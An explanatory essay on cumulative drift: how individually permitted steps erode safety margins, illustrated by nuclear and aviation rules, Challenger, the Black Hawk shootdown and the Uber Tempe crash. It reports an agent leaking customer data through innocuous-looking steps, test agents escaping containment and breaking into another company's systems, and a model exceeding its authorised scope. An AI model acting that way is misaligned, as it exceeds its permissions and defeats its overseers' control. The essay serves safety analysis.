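# Cumulative drift in sequences of AI-mediated actions in high-stakes operations

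## What cumulative drift is and why step-by-step checks miss it

Cumulative drift occurs when a sequence of actions moves an operation into an unsafe state even though each action passed its own check. The problem predates AI. For example, the owner of a nuclear plant may raise its power output, extend its working life, and burn its fuel further than before. Each change meets the regulations, but together they leave the plant very different from the one its designers analysed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) responded to concern that such changes could reduce a plant's original safety margins while the plant still met every regulatory requirement. Similar sequences can occur in aviation, medicine, infrastructure and large software operations, and AI systems now recommend or carry out some of the steps.

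A safety margin is the distance between an operation's present state and the limit beyond which harm becomes likely. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC (1999), gives an example in explaining a rule on plant changes. If the calculated radiation dose to control-room staff after a certain accident is 4 rem (an older unit of dose) and the limit is 5, the margin is 1 rem. Engineers keep margins because they do not know exactly where damage begins. A plant that has used half its margin has harmed nobody, but it has less room for calculation errors or unexpected problems.

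There are two ways to test whether such an operation is still safe. A step check tests one action against its immediate context or the state just before it. A baseline check tests the present state against a fixed earlier reference or a fixed limit. Let x₀ be the state at the start and xₜ the state after action aₜ. Drift has occurred if each action aₜ from a₁ to aₙ passed a step check that used only aₜ and xₜ₋₁, but xₙ is beyond the safety limit. By this definition, drift can occur without any mistake or broken rule, even if every check was done perfectly.

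### A margin that shrinks by permitted steps

Suppose a rule lets staff make any change that removes at most 5% of the remaining margin, and the operation needs at least half its original margin to count as safe. If each change removes the full 5%, an original margin of 100 falls to 95 after the first change, 90.25 after the second, and 100 × 0.95ⁿ after n changes.

| Full-size changes so far | Margin left | Step check (removes at most 5% of what remained) | Baseline check (at least 50 left) |
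|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 | pass | pass |
| 5 | 77.4 | pass | pass |
| 13 | 51.3 | pass | pass |
| 14 | 48.8 | pass | fail |
| 20 | 35.8 | pass | fail |

No change in the table broke the rule, yet after twenty of them about 36% of the margin is left. The baseline check would have stopped the sequence at the fourteenth change. Someone has to use judgement to choose the floor, and a floor of 80 would have stopped it at the fifth.

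Under the 5% rule, each cut is a share of the remaining margin, so the cuts get smaller (the twentieth removes about 1.9 points) and the margin never quite reaches zero. A rule that allowed cuts of 5 points of the *original* margin would exhaust it in exactly twenty changes. Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% delays the loss, so that the margin falls below half at the sixty-ninth change rather than the fourteenth, but an organisation that makes changes easily and often will still get there. These figures describe the worst case the rule permits, since real changes vary in size and some restore margin.

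### Step checks and baselines in real rules

American reactors operate under a rule of nearly this form. The text in force on 9 July 2026, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets a plant's owner make a change without a licence amendment if, among other conditions, it causes no "more than a minimal increase" in the consequences of an accident covered by the plant's safety report. When the NRC introduced that wording in 1999, it set "minimal" for radiation doses at 10% of the difference between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. In an example from draft guidance by the industry's trade body, NEI (2011), a plant with a calculated dose of 4 rem and a limit of 25 rem may add 2.1 rem.

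On its own, this test would still let the margin shrink step by step, only faster. But the NRC also set a fixed guideline value for particular accidents, and the tighter of the two limits applies. One of its examples is a fuel-handling accident with a calculated thyroid dose of 25 rem, a regulatory limit of 300 rem and a guideline of 75 rem. The 10% test alone would let the owner raise the dose to 52.5 rem in one change. A second full-size change would raise it to 77.25 rem, which exceeds the guideline, so the owner would need the regulator's approval. Without the guideline, the owner could make seven full-size changes without asking the regulator, which would raise the dose to about 168 rem and use up more than half of the original margin.

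The NRC had proposed that owners report the effect of each change in a way that let its staff track the cumulative impact, because several "minimal" changes might together produce an unacceptable result. Many commenters called this burdensome and unnecessary, and the NRC dropped it, reasoning that the new criteria and the existing duty to update the safety report were enough. That reasoning seems fair for doses, since there is a fixed numerical limit in addition to the check on each change. It is weaker for accident frequency, where the standard is qualitative and the fixed limit is a broad frequency class. The NRC also accepted industry guidance under which a change in probability too small to distinguish from the uncertainty need not count as an increase. One such change is harmless, but fifty might add up to an increase well above the uncertainty, even though each was recorded as "no increase".

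Checking each change against the plant's present state can catch interactions between changes. Under the NRC rule, the safety report against which owners evaluate a new change includes the effects of changes already made. An evaluator who worked from the original description could miss how a new pump interacts with last year's new valve. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns that the combined effect of several modifications can be larger than the sum of their separate effects, so a simple baseline check that adds up individual estimates may give too low a total. The only remedy is to analyse the whole plant again as it now stands. That is hard, because engineers define margins for specific accident scenarios, and no single figure connects those margins to the plant's overall safety.

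A baseline also has to include the method of measurement. The NRC worried that an owner might revise its analysis, update the safety report, and later find that a physical change passes because the revised analysis gives a more favourable result. It therefore made evaluation methods subject to the same control as pumps and pipes. That control may loosen under a proposed rule, which Power Magazine dates to 1 July 2026. According to ANS's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, the rule would let owners make some changes to methods that previously needed NRC review, provided they adopt an acceptable programme for verifying and validating them.

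Aviation has a tidier arrangement, partly because an aircraft can be weighed. Airlines repaint cabins, replace seats and add equipment, and each job changes the empty weight used in the crew's take-off calculation. The FAA's *Aircraft Weight and Balance Control* (2019) calls for operators of large aircraft to log every weight change of 10 pounds or more. Once the cumulative change exceeds 0.5% of the maximum landing weight, the operator should re-establish the empty weight. For an aircraft with a maximum landing weight of 150,000 pounds, the threshold is 750 pounds, equal to seventy-five additions of 10 pounds, each too small to cause concern on its own. Changes below 10 pounds need not be logged, so even a perfectly kept log can differ from the aircraft's actual weight. Operators therefore normally weigh the aircraft every 36 months, whatever the log shows.

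Medical device rules fall somewhere between these cases. Earlier guidance from the FDA, the US device regulator, let manufacturers make a number of changes without a new application, but told them to compare the changed device each time with the most recently cleared version. A pure step check would have compared it with last month's version. The FDA's baseline moves too, but only when the agency has examined the device again. The replacement guidance of 2017 has manufacturers assess multiple changes both separately and in the aggregate, according to the law firm AGG's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*. ODT's *Regulatory Perspectives* calls the drift that builds up without such checks "device creep".

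### When the harm lies in the combination

Unlike doses and weights, many of the actions AI systems take can't be added up. A check on each of these actions can fail because it keeps no record of earlier ones, rather than because it lacks a fixed number to compare against.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as files, code, e-mail or control interfaces. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches the customer database, reads e-mails that contain personal details, saves what it found to a working file, and sends the result, which includes raw customer data, through an external e-mail service. Searching, reading, saving and sending are all ordinary steps in such a job, and the data leaks only because the agent takes them in this order. An agent's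 trajectory is the full ordered record of its actions and their results. Dhodapkar and Pishori use "safety drift" for a trajectory that violates a safety property although each action looked safe in its context.

They go further and claim that checks on single steps fundamentally cannot detect this. Whether that is true depends on the information and limits the check can use. A filter that detected customer records in the outgoing message would have caught this leak at the last step without any information about the earlier ones. If the agent had paraphrased the records or sent them in pieces, the filter would have needed access to what the agent had read before. A step check can come close to a baseline check if it has the history and a fixed limit to test it against, such as "no customer data leaves the company". But in the shrinking-margin example, a checker could have a record of all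 thirteen earlier changes and still have to approve the fourteenth, because the rule sets no minimum margin.

The problem can arise even when an AI system does not act by itself. An AI-mediated action is an operational step that an AI system recommended, prepared, approved or carried out. For example, a police officer might stop a passer-by because face-recognition software has matched the passer-by to a wanted person. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, cites the results that South Wales Police published for fifteen deployments at public events. The software helped to catch 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alerts were wrong. Dietterich thought that the force could still use it reliably with careful procedures, including a human check of every alarm. He may be right, but finding out whether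 officers check the 2,000th alert as carefully as the 20th requires examining the sequence of checks, not just a single alert.

### Compounding error and data drift

Cumulative drift is easy to confuse with compounding error, partly because the same calculation describes both. If a task has twenty steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The same figure appears at the bottom of the table above, where it is the share of margin left after twenty changes that all went as planned. With compounding error, at least one step fails in the other 64% of cases, and a good enough step check would find the failure.

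The two problems need different remedies. Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% increases the chance of completing twenty steps without an error from 36% to about 82%. But it doesn't help when twenty steps each follow the rule and together produce a state that nobody would have approved as a single change. Real operations have both problems at once, and an investigator who finds one failed step may be tempted to stop there, even though the safety margin had been shrinking for years before that step failed.

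In machine learning, data drift is a change in the inputs a model receives. For example, a hospital buys a new scanner, and a model trained on the old scanner's images begins to misread the new ones. This can happen without anyone taking an unsafe action, and there may be no sequence of decisions to examine. Data drift can still contribute to cumulative drift. If the model checks other people's steps, its approvals become less reliable as its inputs change, while the record of passed checks looks as good as before.

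### Minutes, months and years

Drift builds up on three timescales, and each needs its own baseline.

Within a single agent's task, drift happens over minutes. Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded 357 agent runs of 2 to 25 steps, with an average of 8.3, so an agent can go from a harmless start to a violation within a dozen actions. The natural reference for measuring this drift is the task's original instruction and permissions.

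Over weeks or months of repeated use, people change how they work with the system. A pharmacist who reads every AI-prepared order in the first week may be skimming them by the third month, after several hundred that needed no correction. Each quick approval is reasonable given the one before. To see the change, a manager would need a record of how often staff examined and rejected orders at the beginning, which exists only if someone thought to make it.

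In an organisation, drift can take years. It often happens through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept departures from a safety norm because no disaster has followed. Organisations set baselines through full re-examinations at long intervals. *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants*, published by the United Nations' nuclear agency, the IAEA, recommends one about every ten years, partly because plant modifications may by then have had a cumulative effect on safety. That interval may be too long if changes come quickly.

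Some organisations seem to hold their margins better than others. A high-reliability organisation is one that runs hazardous technology with very few serious accidents; the standard examples are aircraft carriers, nuclear power stations and the electricity grid. The idea arose partly in answer to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 that in sufficiently complex systems catastrophic accidents are unavoidable. Researchers who studied these organisations summed up their habits under five headings, which Dietterich applies to teams of people and AI systems:

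- preoccupation with failure, which includes the study of near misses
- reluctance to simplify, so that people with different training offer rival explanations of the same event
- sensitivity to operations, with a small group that always knows what the system is doing and why
- commitment to resilience, which teams build by practising for surprises
- flexible structure, in which any member can raise an alarm and halt operations

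The first habit bears most directly on drift. These organisations treat a long absence of failure as a sign that they are not looking hard enough, whereas a record of passed step checks encourages people to believe roughly the opposite. A clean accident record is poor evidence of high reliability, since an organisation thirteen permitted changes into the sequence above may also have one. Karlene Roberts, one of the founders of this research, proposed a more demanding test, under which an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not.

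## How organisations drift towards accidents

Most of what researchers know about drift in organisations comes from accident investigations, and three accounts have shaped the field. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described the pressures that move everyday work towards danger. Diane Vaughan traced years of decisions to accept one technical fault. Scott Snook, an American army officer, studied military units that had each settled into their own way of working.

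### Why work moves towards the limit

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured a workplace as a space bounded by three limits, the points at which the operation fails economically, the workload becomes more than staff will accept, and the work stops being safe. Inside these limits people have a good deal of freedom, because no instruction covers every detail of a job. They try things out, and their methods vary from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules.

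Two pressures bias this variation towards the safety limit. Managers want the same result at lower cost, which moves work away from economic failure. Staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from an unacceptable workload. Rasmussen thought a "systematic migration" towards the safety limit very likely. If people cannot undo the step that crosses the limit, an accident may follow even though nobody decided to take a risk.

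People inside the organisation may miss this drift because random variation hides it at first. As an illustration (not Rasmussen's), suppose each change in working method moves the operation about one unit in a random direction, plus a tenth of a unit towards the safety limit. After n changes, the random part is typically about √n and the steady part is n/10. After 25 changes these are 5 and 2.5, so an observer sees mostly noise. After 100 changes both are 10, and after 400 the random part is 20 and the steady part is 40.

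Backup protection makes the drift even harder to see. Hazardous plants have several layers of defence, so when one lapses, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Rasmussen expected such defences to decay wherever cost pressure dominates. Layered defences also make how far one person can safely go depend on what other people have done. His example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Added equipment, overweight lorries and too many passengers had made it less stable. Elsewhere in the company, managers had moved the ship to a harbour with a different berth and put its crew under time pressure. People in separate departments were each trying to save money or time, and none could see the combined result.

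Rasmussen concluded that preventing the last error before such an accident does little good, since some other ordinary variation would probably cause it later. He also doubted two common remedies. If engineers widen the safety margin, people tend to adapt until they have used it up. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure only while someone keeps them going. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it.

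That advice suits an aircraft's weight, which an airline can measure, but it is harder to follow when nobody knows where the limit is. Rasmussen's model is also qualitative. He supported it with his reading of court reports on Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and other disasters, and did not measure an organisation as it drifted.

### How an anomaly becomes a precedent

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters had failed. A primary and a backup rubber O-ring sealed each joint, and the designers had expected no hot gas to touch either ring. The fullest record of earlier flights is in the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission.

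Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance from this case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In each cycle, engineers notice damage that the design did not predict, investigate it and find an explanation. Reviewers then formally accept the damage within stated bounds. After the shuttle flies and comes back, the next review starts from the damage already accepted instead of from the original design.

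| Flight | What engineers found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inch of erosion on a primary ring | No mention at the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion on two primary rings | Acceptable: calculated maximum 0.090 inch, and a ring with 0.095 inch cut away had sealed in a test |
| January 1985, at 53°F | Hot gas past primary rings; heat on a backup ring for the first time | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
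| April 1985 | A primary ring that had eroded 0.171 inch and never sealed; 0.032 inch of erosion on its backup | A formal launch constraint, which the project manager then waived flight by flight |

The 1984 decision set a numerical allowance for an unexpected fault. The gap between 0.090 and 0.095 inch is about 5%, and the allowance depended on a calculation about a process that engineers did not yet understand.

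One of the safety checks made the damage more frequent. After assembling a joint, technicians tested it by pumping air between the rings. Putty in the joint could hide a faulty ring, so they raised the test pressure to blow through the putty. This left holes in the putty that let jets of hot gas reach the rings. In the nozzle joints, problems appeared on 12% of flights before the first increase in pressure and on 56% after it. At the highest pressure, they appeared on 88% of flights, or seven out of eight. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, knew that the test could contribute to erosion. They kept the higher pressure because it assured them that the primary ring could seal.

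The damage from April 1985 was well beyond the predicted maximum, so in effect a baseline check had failed. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, imposed a launch constraint. He then waived it for six flights in a row before *Challenger*'s last. He told the Presidential Commission that a constraint meant checking whether recent observations were "within our experience base". This replaced a fixed limit with a comparison against earlier flights. Mulloy could both impose and waive the constraint, and he was also responsible for having the boosters ready to fly. The two levels of management above Marshall apparently did not know about the constraint.

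How well a fixed limit works therefore depends on the rule about who may waive it, and on accurate records. Five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the erosion problem as closed in the tracking system. Mulloy called this a mistake, and it kept the problem from coming up as an open constraint at the last review.

On the night before the launch, managers considered whether cold weather made damage more likely. They compared only the flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. Damage had occurred on 3 of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F or above, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. These counts cover the joints between booster segments, where *Challenger*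 failed after launching with those joints at about 31°F. The nozzle joints had also suffered damage on many warm flights, which probably made the pattern harder to see.

Thiokol at first advised against launching below 53°F. The Presidential Commission found, in its chapter on the launch decision, that the people who made the final decision did not know about this advice. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

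The Commission and Vaughan read this history differently. The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk, apparently because they "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, called this a kind of Russian roulette. Vaughan chose NASA as a likely case of misconduct, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but changed her mind after reading the original documents, which showed people consistently following their rules.

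In *System Effects*, a later chapter, Vaughan explained why the warnings seemed weaker at the time than they do now. A flight with little or no damage might follow a damaged one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Engineers did not expect the most alarming damage to recur because it arose in such unusual circumstances, while milder damage became so common that it looked like normal operation. Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which an organisation's division of work hides the seriousness of a problem although nobody conceals it. After the cold flight of January 1985, for example, one level of review received an 18-page analysis that mentioned temperature, but the top level received a single chart that did not mention it.

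Vaughan's explanation fits the formal record better than the gambling one, because NASA did stop flights for faults it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. But it does not fit some of the engineers, who did not see the damage as normal even though the organisation kept accepting it. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in writing that a seal failure could cause "loss of human life". His colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. Ebeling told the Commission that he had voiced this concern, but "not to the right people".

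### When local practices meet

On 14 April 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, including officials who worked with the region's Kurds. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the fighter pilots did not know the Black Hawks were in the area. The crew of an AWACS, an aircraft that controls other aircraft by radar, did know, but they did not mention the helicopters when the pilots twice told them that they had failed to identify two radar contacts electronically. Each pilot then made one pass, probably too fast and too far away to see any markings, and the lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters.

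In a book on the shootdown, Snook attributed it to practical drift, which the publisher describes as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners write one set of procedures for a whole operation. Each unit then adjusts them to its own daily work, which does no harm while the units have little to do with each other. But each unit still expects the others to follow the written procedures, and it becomes dangerous when units interact and rely on that mistaken expectation.

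Much of the GAO's evidence fits this. On paper, the fighters were to enter the zone first and clear it for everyone else, so their pilots had reason to think no friendly aircraft would be there. But the operation had never properly integrated Army helicopters with Air Force flying, and the military added Black Hawk flight times to the daily flying orders only after the shootdown. The written orders also required pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to a commander on board the AWACS, who had the authority to stop an attack. The pilots did not do so, and a representative of the Air Force's accident board said that making such a report "may not have been common practice".

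Officers who had run the operation gave the GAO a simpler explanation: poor discipline among the F-15 pilots. One said that rivalry with F-16 pilots may have contributed to a rush to shoot. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an instruction to break off another interception, and the director of operations afterwards repeated the reporting rule aloud.

The two explanations are compatible, since poor discipline in one unit is a kind of local practice. But the reminder makes it harder to argue that the pilots had simply forgotten the rule. It also shows that repeating an instruction may do little to change an established habit. Neither explanation fully accounts for the missing electronic response. The accident board blamed it on a wrong code in the helicopters, but a later Air Force analysis could not establish the cause.

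Preventing the shootdown would have required a different kind of check from preventing the *Challenger* accident. NASA's reviewers repeatedly examined the O-ring damage and accepted it, so a better review might have helped. In Iraq, each unit could have checked its own work carefully and found nothing wrong. Someone had to compare what the units were doing with the procedure they all relied on, and then correct one or the other.

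### What drift theory can and cannot show

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed these ideas in *Drift into Failure* (2011). *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) credits him with adding a time dimension: under sustained competitive pressure, each small adaptation makes the next one easier to justify. Rasmussen had already described the pressure and the gradual movement, so the addition is modest. Its main value may be in connecting Rasmussen's work to Vaughan's. The pressure comes from outside, but a decision made under it sets a precedent, so it takes less pressure to make a similar decision later.

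The weakness of all these accounts is that people usually identify drift after an accident. Someone who knows that the O-rings failed can pick out every decision about them and arrange those decisions in sequence. But every shuttle mission had anomalies in many parts, and engineers accepted many faults that never caused an accident. An investigator who traced the history of one of those faults might find the same sequence of reviews and waivers.

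Researchers also seldom study organisations that deviated and had no accident. Suppose 1 organisation in 100 has a major accident in a given period, and investigators find drift behind every accident. If half of the accident-free organisations have also drifted, one that has drifted has about a 2% chance of an accident, only twice the average. If 5% of them have drifted, the chance is about 17%. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases using accident reports alone. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their own examples show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure.

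Defenders of the theory can point to warnings written before an accident. In a memo of January 1978, eight years before the *Challenger* accident, Marshall engineers predicted "catastrophic failure" from leaking joints, so they had recognised the danger without the benefit of hindsight. This is a good reply for *Challenger*, though it would be stronger if someone had counted how many similar memos about other parts predicted failures that never happened.

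They can also point to the shuttle *Columbia*, lost with its crew of seven in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. Foam had been coming off for years, and engineers had repeatedly judged it safe to fly. Vaughan's account, published seven years earlier, described the new case well. But researchers noticed *Columbia*, too, because it failed. Vaughan also worked on the staff of the investigation board that drew the comparison, so the case was not an independent test of her account.

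The broadest evidence is a review of thirty-three studies by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues (2023), covering oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Barkett and colleagues report that it found consistent evidence of normalised deviance in every sector, which makes it unlikely that NASA was a special case. But the review was qualitative and examined how researchers had applied Vaughan's idea, and researchers who set out to apply an idea will tend to find it. The review also does not give the rate of normalised deviance among organisations that had no accident.

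Some deviations are useful. Rasmussen observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, and that civil servants can disrupt an office without striking by "working-according-to-rules". Researchers have repeatedly found that nuclear operators modify their instructions, often for sensible reasons of workload and timing. But a deviation can help for years and then fail. According to Barkett and colleagues, operators before the Three Mile Island accident handled routine anomalies informally because they could not treat every one as a possible crisis. When several anomalies occurred together, neither the written procedures nor the informal habits fitted the situation.

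A gap between rule and practice is a reason to find out whether the practice has reduced a safety margin and whether anyone has checked. The gap does not by itself establish danger. The theory is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting which organisation will fail next.

### Whether organisations can resist drift

Researchers who study high-reliability organisations think that these organisations' habits can limit drift. Charles Perrow is more pessimistic about systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, the control-room instruments gave partly contradictory readings, and operators acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition.

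The shuttle gives some support to each side. The leak test supports Perrow, because a precaution interacted with the putty and increased the damage it was meant to guard against. But Vaughan notes that NASA's internal safety organisation had lost staff and skills, and depended on the agency it was supposed to check for its funding. The high-reliability researchers could fairly say that NASA failed to maintain the right habits, and that this proves nothing about organisations that do maintain them.

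That reply has limits. NASA's pre-launch review was formal, adversarial and open to specialists from across the agency, much like what these researchers seem to recommend. It still approved the O-rings flight after flight, because everyone relied on the same project engineers for the analysis. After *Challenger*, NASA brought astronauts into management and set up a new headquarters safety office. But the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw, and budget decisions by the White House and Congress undermined other improvements before *Columbia*. This fits Rasmussen's point that resistance works only while somebody keeps it up.

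The two sides are partly describing different kinds of accident. Perrow's kind can happen in a plant that has not drifted, if two parts interact in a way nobody expected. Drift can also cause an accident in a fairly simple system. Better habits should help more against drift than against a sudden, unforeseen interaction, because there is usually time to notice drift. Neither side has good comparative data. Researchers chose the reliable organisations because they had few accidents, which is the reverse of drift theory's selection problem.

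### Whether AI developers are drifting

Barkett and colleagues apply the theory to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They take four mechanisms from the research on accidents and argue that all four are present at once:

- production pressure, as competition between companies and between the United States and China puts the burden of proof on whoever argues for delay
- false assurance from past success, as a model that passes its tests and causes no disaster seems to confirm both the model and the tests
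- structural secrecy, as safety teams, product teams and executives work with different information and incentives
- weakened independent oversight, as companies write and enforce the policies that are supposed to restrain them, much as Boeing's own employees did certification work on the 737 MAX

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Barkett and colleagues take this as evidence that the concern is no longer hypothetical.

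They argue by analogy, and they acknowledge that they have no records from inside the AI companies comparable to NASA's. They also grant that AI developers talk about these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did, but they doubt that awareness is enough. The departures of safety researchers and the repeated revisions of safety policies are consistent with drift, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

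The word "deviance" is also harder to apply to AI development than to NASA. NASA had a design that allowed no erosion, so anyone could see the departure, but AI development has few settled standards, and current industry practice easily becomes the standard. The best available baseline may be a company's own earlier promises. Barkett and colleagues propose a test along these lines. If a company's policy changes follow new safety information, it is probably learning, but if they follow competitive events and become more permissive, normalisation is the better explanation.

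By this test, Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 looks like normalisation. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the new policy dropped that pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But every company in a close race can use that argument, and it gets stronger as the race gets closer, which is when a commitment to pause would matter most.

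OpenAI's conduct later in the year is evidence to the contrary. Axios reported that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). In September it paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It also cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users authorised (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026). Anthropic, despite its weaker pledge, also paused work in its higher-risk training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 2026).

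These decisions are evidence against any strong claim that competition has left AI developers unable to stop. They are weaker evidence against the claim that developers are drifting, because most of the pauses followed incidents that nobody could ignore. NASA also stopped for obvious threats, but it came to accept ambiguous ones. The shelved release is better evidence of resistance to drift, because the company acted on a test result without waiting for harm to the public.

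Even so, OpenAI chose the test and can decide what counts as passing, a position similar to Mulloy's with the launch constraint. The conditions it sets for resuming training, and whether it keeps to them if a competitor releases a stronger model first, will be better evidence about drift than its decision to pause.

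## Reconstructing an accident after it has happened

Investigators can find drift only if their method lets them record it. Some methods cover only what broke and who made a mistake, so investigators either leave out a decision that looked reasonable at the time or record it as a mistake. Four families of method are well established: event chains and fault trees, layered defences, Rasmussen's AcciMap, and Nancy Leveson's CAST. Applying all four to the same accident makes their differences easier to see.

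### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's own data.

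| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then travelling in the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still after each change, otherwise travelling in the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling in the next lane |
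| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Warning sound and a plan to slow gradually |

The software detected the pedestrian early enough. But each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so she seemed to be standing still. It also couldn't account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross.

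When the software recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It would then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded a warning and began to slow gradually. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could not help because Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

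Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. Then it gave both jobs to a single operator. On the night of the collision the operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console where she had put the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

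The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed contributing factors including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### Event chains and fault trees

An investigator builds an accident chain by starting with a timeline, working back from the harm, and asking what had to happen for each event to occur. The result is an ordered series of links. In principle, removing any one of them would have prevented the accident.

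A fault tree expresses the same reasoning in logical form. The analyst puts the accident at the top and the conditions that could produce it underneath. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, and an OR gate joins conditions when any one of them is enough. For Tempe, the collision (C) required a pedestrian in the car's path (P), no braking by Volvo's system (V), no effective braking by Uber's (U), and no timely action by the operator (O), so C = P and V and U and O. The analyst then lists the cut sets, which are the combinations of conditions sufficient to cause the accident. This tree has one cut set, which contains all four conditions.

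Stanton, Salmon and colleagues analysed this collision using eight methods, including a fault tree, in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019). The tree has only AND gates because everything in it happened. Its branches include the pedestrian's choice of crossing point, the disabled Volvo braking and the driver's late reaction. The tree traces the late reaction to the phone, and the phone to long shifts, overconfidence in the automation and being alone in the car. It therefore includes the loss of the second operator only as a condition, without showing who made that decision or why.

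The test of removing one link works well for the Volvo system. Volvo simulated twenty variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming the system's sensors worked perfectly. The braking avoided the collision in seventeen and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

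The test works badly for the one-second delay, because removing the delay alone would not have made the car brake hard. The software did not brake hard when it calculated that it could not prevent a collision within its braking limits, and it would still have reached that result. It also let deceleration increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If Uber had removed both the delay and that rule, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact at about 35 mph instead of 39. With the build-up limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives about 23 mph.

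Three settings combined to prevent useful braking, and changing any one of them alone would have achieved little. A fault-tree box marked "system failed to brake" does not show this. Fault trees are generally poor at representing continuously changing quantities, such as speed, and interactions between components.

### How far back the account should go

A chain of causes has no natural beginning, and nothing in the method determines how far back an investigator should trace it. This is called the stopping problem. In the Uber case, the operator was alone because Uber had combined two jobs, which let it run more test cars. According to Stanton and colleagues, Uber had originally planned to test in California, but the state revoked its vehicle registrations in a dispute over permits, and Arizona's governor encouraged the company to test there instead. Behind these decisions was a race between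 companies to put the first fully autonomous car on the road.

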